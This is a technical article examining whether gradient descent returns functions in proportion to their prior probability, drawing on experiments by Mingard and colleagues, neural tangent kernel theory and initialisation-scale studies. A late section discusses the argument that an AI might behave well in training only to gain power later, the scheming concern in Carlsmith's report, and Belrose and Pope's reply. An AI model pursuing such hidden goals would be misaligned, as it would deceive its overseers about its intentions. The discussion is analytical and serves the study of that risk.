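The average is very hard to estimate from a sample. In 31 million dimensions, a direction with a radius only 1% longer contributes about 10^(134,000) times as much volume. Nearly all of the volume lies in rare, long directions, and a thousand random directions will almost certainly miss them. The estimator is correct on average, but almost every estimate is far too low, possibly by millions of orders of magnitude. Large overestimates are very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^(−m).

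Because of this asymmetry, the larger of two estimates is almost always the better one. Scherlis and Belrose used this rule to test a refinement that samples flat directions more often and corrects for the oversampling. They find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The refinement clearly raised the estimates, but nobody knows how far they still are from the true value.

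The 3.6 × 10⁸ decimal digits are about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store one. Fixing a weight of typical initial size to within a thousandth of the prior's standard deviation takes only about 10 bits, and most networks tolerate rounding at least that coarse. So either the probability is still a severe underestimate, or many weights have grown to several times their initial standard deviation, where a Gaussian prior gives them very little probability, or both. The choice of tolerance matters less. The probability grew roughly like the tolerance to the power N/2, so allowing ten times the divergence would lower the exponent only from 360 million to about 344 million.

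The figure also covers only one region of weight space, and other regions can compute the same function. Reorderings of the units are again too few to matter, but other weight settings that produce the same behaviour might contribute far more. Such a small probability does not rule out good generalisation. The Pythia models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so 1.2 billion bits come to less than 0.003 nats per token. The error formula for guess and check does not apply to a language model, which never fits its training text perfectly, but it also compares ln(1/p) with the amount of data.

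Scherlis and Belrose tested whether local volume is related to generalisation by comparing two 3.4-million-parameter image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the ordinary training images but generalised worse. As they had predicted, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume. The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

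The comparison involves one pair of networks. Poisoning forces a network to learn something extra, which would be expected to reduce its volume, so the comparison supports the link between volume and complexity more directly than the claim that ordinary training favours large volumes. The timing is also consistent with that link. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, just as its losses on the validation images and the poison images began to diverge sharply.

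## Testing whether trained networks behave like draws from the prior

Trained networks and random interpolators both start as draws from the initial distribution, but gradient descent then moves a trained network's weights until it fits the training data. If training returned each function as often as sampling random interpolators does, the initial distribution would explain which functions training finds.

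The test uses a fixed training set and identifies each function, as before, by its labels on a list of test inputs. Each function that fits the training set has two probabilities. Its Bayesian probability is the chance that a random interpolator computes it, which is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Its training probability is the chance that a network trained from a new random initialisation computes it.

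### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both. To estimate the training probability, they trained up to a million networks per experiment, stopped each one once it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each labelling of the test images occurred. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images.

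Sampling random networks until enough of them fit the training data would take far too long, so they replaced the random network with the Gaussian process it approaches at infinite width. With squared loss and labels coded as −1 and +1, the posterior of this process is also Gaussian. They drew a million sets of test outputs from it and used the signs as labels.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 images in two classes. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior is the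 main reason these networks generalise, and that the biases of SGD are a second-order effect.

The comparison with 10³⁰ makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Any two methods with 98% accuracy will produce labellings close to the truth, and only 166,751 labellings have three mistakes or fewer. Agreeing on the same few tens of those is still a substantial result, but it does not amount to 913 separate successes. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are almost independent, and that each image has its own error rate. Ten hard images can produce 1,024 labellings, so most of the agreement probably means that both methods often misclassify the same few images, at about the same rates.

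### Where the agreement weakens

For runs with squared loss, the table gives the share of each probability that belongs to functions found by both methods. The film-review network was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The ionosphere data are radar measurements.

| Data | Error, trained (%) | Error, Gaussian process (%) | Shared part of training probability (%) | Shared part of Bayesian probability (%) |
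|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 images | 1.88 | 1.61 | 97.7 | 99.96 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | – | – | about 40 | – |
| MNIST, 10,000 images, 20% of labels randomised | 13.4 | 5.80 | 24.3 | 99.3 |
| Ionosphere, 301 examples | 4.59 | 5.41 | 99.8 | 43.1 |
| IMDB film reviews | 5.22 | 5.04 | 77.0 | 54.1 |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 trained networks, so some of the missing overlap is due to small samples. The result with randomised labels is harder to dismiss, because trained networks made more than twice as many errors as the Gaussian process, and three quarters of the time they computed functions that never appeared in a million draws from the posterior.

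Mingard and colleagues explain the pattern with a heuristic argument. If some functions fill vastly more of weight space than others, gradient descent is likely to reach the large regions first, whatever its biases. If the regions differ less in size, as they do when many labels are wrong, those biases matter more. This fits the comparisons with random interpolators, which gradient descent outperformed most on very small training sets.

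The choice of optimiser and batch size also affects test error. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128, the average test error on MNIST was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. The prior was the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the differences. They matter when choosing an optimiser, though they are small next to a range of 30 orders of magnitude.

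### The Gaussian process as a stand-in

These experiments compare a trained network with an infinitely wide one, not with random interpolators of the same architecture. The conditions also differ in smaller ways. The Gaussian process included small random biases, whereas the fully connected networks started with biases of zero. The Gaussian process posterior also requires outputs close to −1 or +1 on the training images, while a random interpolator's outputs only have to have the right sign.

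For cross-entropy loss the posterior has no simple formula, so Mingard and colleagues approximated it with expectation propagation, which tends to give probabilities that are too low. They corrected this by multiplying all the probabilities in each experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the ranking of functions, so these experiments can show that the two methods rank functions similarly, but not that their probabilities are equal. An earlier test by Valle Pérez and colleagues, on a function of a few bits, also found close agreement, but it too relied on a Gaussian process.

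A more basic problem is that the Gaussian process describes wide networks, and theory predicts that training changes the hidden layers of such networks least. The close match on MNIST therefore provides little evidence about networks whose hidden layers change substantially during training.

Some versions of gradient descent sample from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes one, called Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight at each step. If the noise is matched to the step size and the steps are small, the weights eventually follow the posterior. In ordinary SGD, the noise comes from the choice of batch and is stronger in some directions than in others. Training also normally stops long before the weights reach their long-run distribution.

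### The wide-network case

For very wide networks one can calculate the distribution of trained functions. Near the starting weights w₀, the network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀),

where f₀ is the untrained function and ∇f₀(x) lists the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight. Lazy training means that this approximation stays accurate until the end. It happens in wide networks because the effects of many weights add up, so each one needs to move only slightly. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that below a certain learning rate the network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linear version, where n is the width. When they trained ReLU networks on 128 MNIST images, the relative change in the middle layers' weights fell like 1/n.

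Take a single training example with input x₁ and target y, and the loss ½(f(x₁) − y)². One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η·(f(x₁) − y)·∇f₀(x₁), so the output at any other input x changes by

−η·(f(x₁) − y)·Θ(x, x₁), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a step on one input moves the output at another. At every step, the output at x moves r = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁) times as far as the output at x₁. Training ends when the output at x₁ has moved from f₀(x₁) to y, so

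f(x) = f₀(x) + r·(y − f₀(x₁)).

With many examples the formula has the same form, with r replaced by a product of matrices of Θ values.

In an infinitely wide network Θ is the same for every draw, and f₀ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance K. The trained output f(x) is then Gaussian as well, with

mean r·y and variance K(x, x) − 2r·K(x, x₁) + r²·K(x₁, x₁).

Bayesian conditioning on f(x₁) = y gives the same two expressions with k = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) in place of r. The trained networks' variance is larger than the posterior variance by K(x₁, x₁)·(r − k)². Predictions from networks trained from different initialisations therefore vary at least as much as draws from the posterior do, and their mean differs from the posterior mean unless r = k.

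For example, a network might have one hidden layer of ReLU units with He weights and no biases, and outputs scaled to variance 1. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and of equal length, k is 1/π, or about 0.32. In the usual convention for this theory, both layers contribute equally to Θ(x₁, x₁), but the input layer contributes nothing to Θ(x, x₁) because the inputs are uncorrelated. So r is half of k, or about 0.16. After training on y = 1, outputs at x have mean 0.16 and variance 0.92, whereas the Bayesian posterior has mean 0.32 and variance 0.90.

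Lee and colleagues conclude that networks trained in this way are generally not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model. The main exception is training only the last layer. The output's derivatives with respect to that layer's weights are the signals from the last hidden layer, whose inner products give K, so r = k and each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior. Lee and colleagues credit this method, "sample-then-optimise", to Matthews and colleagues (2017). Another exception is a network without activation functions or biases, where Θ is a multiple of K. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes exact Bayesian inference as a very special case of training many networks by gradient descent. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) modifies the training of all layers so that the result is again a posterior draw, but for a prior with covariance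 Θ rather than the network's own prior.

With noisy labels, sampling from the posterior of a linear model requires two further changes. After drawing weights from the prior, *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) adds random noise to the targets and penalises the distance from the drawn weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to conditioning the drawn weights on the data directly. Ordinary weight decay instead penalises the distance from zero, so the best weights in a linear model are the same for every starting point.

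Mingard and colleagues included the tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent, in their MNIST experiment. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD. But ten million draws from it missed functions that made up 34% of SGD's probability, so it matched SGD less well than the Bayesian posterior did. The researchers could not explain this, but suspected that the theory's assumption of infinitely small steps might be the cause.

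### When the hidden layers learn

In lazy training, Θ is fixed before training, and so is the network's measure of which inputs are similar. When the hidden layers learn features, Θ changes in response to the labels. The formula for r then no longer holds, and the distribution of trained functions need not be Gaussian. Hanin accordingly claims only that in "some cases" properties of the untrained network determine its behaviour throughout training.

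A model with two weights and output a·b illustrates the change. Its tangent kernel is a² + b². Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so after training to a target y the kernel is

√[(a₀² − b₀²)² + 4y²],

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting weights. Let the target be 1. Starting from a = 10 and b = 0, the kernel goes from 100 to 100.02, which is lazy training. Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, it grows 200-fold, from 0.01 to 2. Both starting points compute the same function, which is zero.

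The prior over functions therefore does not capture everything that training depends on. In a larger network, two initialisations that compute the same function can produce trained networks that differ on new inputs. Maximal update parametrisation is a clear example, because its outputs start near zero and its hidden layers keep learning at any width.

### Initialisation memory

Das and colleagues measured how much the initial weight scale still affects test accuracy after training. They multiply the standard deviation of LeCun's rule by a factor σ_w, so He's rule corresponds to a σ_w of about 1.41. They evaluate each network at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest. For each training method, they average the test accuracy over random seeds at each scale. The initialisation memory, or spread, is the difference between the highest and lowest of these averages.

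The main experiment trained a nine-layer residual network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. It used every combination of 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks. Each run made 300 passes through the 40,000 training images, without data augmentation, and started with a low learning rate of 0.001.

With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. The networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. At the same batch size the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimiser. AdamW and Muon used a little weight decay but Adam used none, so weight decay does not explain the small spreads.

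Longer training with SGD did not remove the spread, which was still about 26 points after 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate, although this control used one seed and five scales. This may be because, in the two-weight model, a step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the current error. This factor is very close to 1 when η is small, and once the model fits the data, g is zero and the effect of the initial weights stops fading.

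Larger steps and weight decay did help networks forget their initialisation. Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on sums they call clocks. For SGD without weight decay, the clock is the sum of η²/b over all steps, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. With a decay coefficient λ, the clock is the sum of λη. The table gives both clocks for 300 passes, ignoring the gradual reduction of the learning rate. Most rows come from a single seed.

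| Learning rate | Batch size | Decay coefficient | Clock | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0 | η²/b: 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0 | η²/b: 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0 | η²/b: 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 0 | η²/b: 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.01 | λη: 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.001 | λη: 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.005 | λη: 4.7 | 0.9 |

Settings with similar clocks have similar spreads even when their learning rates differ tenfold. In the two-weight model, weight decay multiplies a² − b² by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates. A clock of 0.94 leaves 15% of the difference, and a clock of 4.7 leaves less than a ten-thousandth. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way of organising the results, since they have proved them only for simple linear networks.

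Finally, they tried a standard well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. With batches of 128, the networks reached 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study, at both scales tested (0.1 and 2.5).

### Forgetting the scale is not forgetting the prior

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training and not from the initial distribution. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it varies only the scale of the weights. They note that they did not study the distribution of the biases or the relative scales of different layers.

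Batch normalisation widens the gap. If a normalisation layer follows each convolution, as is usual in such networks, it cancels the scale of the weights, so networks at scales 0.1 and 2.5 start with almost the same distribution over labellings. But the size of a training step relative to the weights differs by a factor of 625 for SGD and only 25 for Adam, which may partly explain why Adam's results depend less on the scale.

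If SGD returned functions in proportion to their prior probability, these networks should generalise about equally well at every scale. The 26.5-point spread is therefore evidence that slow SGD does not sample from the prior in this way. The zero spread under the tuned recipe could occur whether training keeps the prior's preferences or erases them, since those preferences were nearly the same at both scales.

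### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

The same question arises in a dispute about AI safety. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses the argument that a great many goals would lead a capable AI system to behave well in training in order to gain power later, while relatively few are goals its developers intended, so training is more likely to produce one of the first kind. Carlsmith relies mainly on a looser version, in which the number of such goals is only a reason to take the possibility seriously. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because the functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. The MNIST experiment supports this reply against any argument that counts all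 functions equally, since SGD usually found labellings with at most three mistakes, which make up about one in 10²⁵ of the total. But the reply does not show that training favours the intended goals. That depends on how probable each goal is under the initial distribution and how far training follows those probabilities, and nobody has measured either for the goals of an AI system.

### Checks to run on a claim about the prior

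The easiest way to test whether a network generalises well because of its prior is to keep the architecture and initial distribution fixed while changing the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. If test error varies more across these settings than between random seeds, the prior cannot explain the extra variation.

Experiments that change the initial scale need to rule out the effect of step size. If a layer is followed by normalisation, multiplying its initial weights by c, its SGD learning rate by c² and its weight decay by 1/c² keeps every weight at c times its value in the unscaled network. The two networks then compute the same function throughout training, apart from rounding and the effect of a small constant in the normalisation formula. If the difference in results between scales disappears after this correction, it came from the step size.

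A more direct test is to change the prior, for example by replacing ReLU with tanh or making the biases random. Sampling untrained networks first will show whether the distribution over functions changed. The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each version, because otherwise the comparison may only show which version trains faster.

Comparing full training with training only the last layer, from the same starting weights, can show how much learning in the hidden layers contributes. In a wide network, training only the last layer gives approximate draws from the Bayesian posterior. The last hidden layer needs at least as many units as there are training examples, or the network may be unable to fit them. If full training does much better, the starting features and the prior over functions are not enough to explain the result.

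Comparisons between a trained network and a Gaussian process should look at individual inputs, particularly hard ones, because two accurate methods will agree on the easy ones. They also need a control, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a network with a different architecture. If the control makes the same mistakes as the trained network about as often as the Gaussian process does, the agreement reflects which images are hard and is not evidence for this particular prior. Repeating the comparison with a tenth of the data and with a fifth of the labels randomised is also useful, since the agreement on MNIST broke down in both cases.
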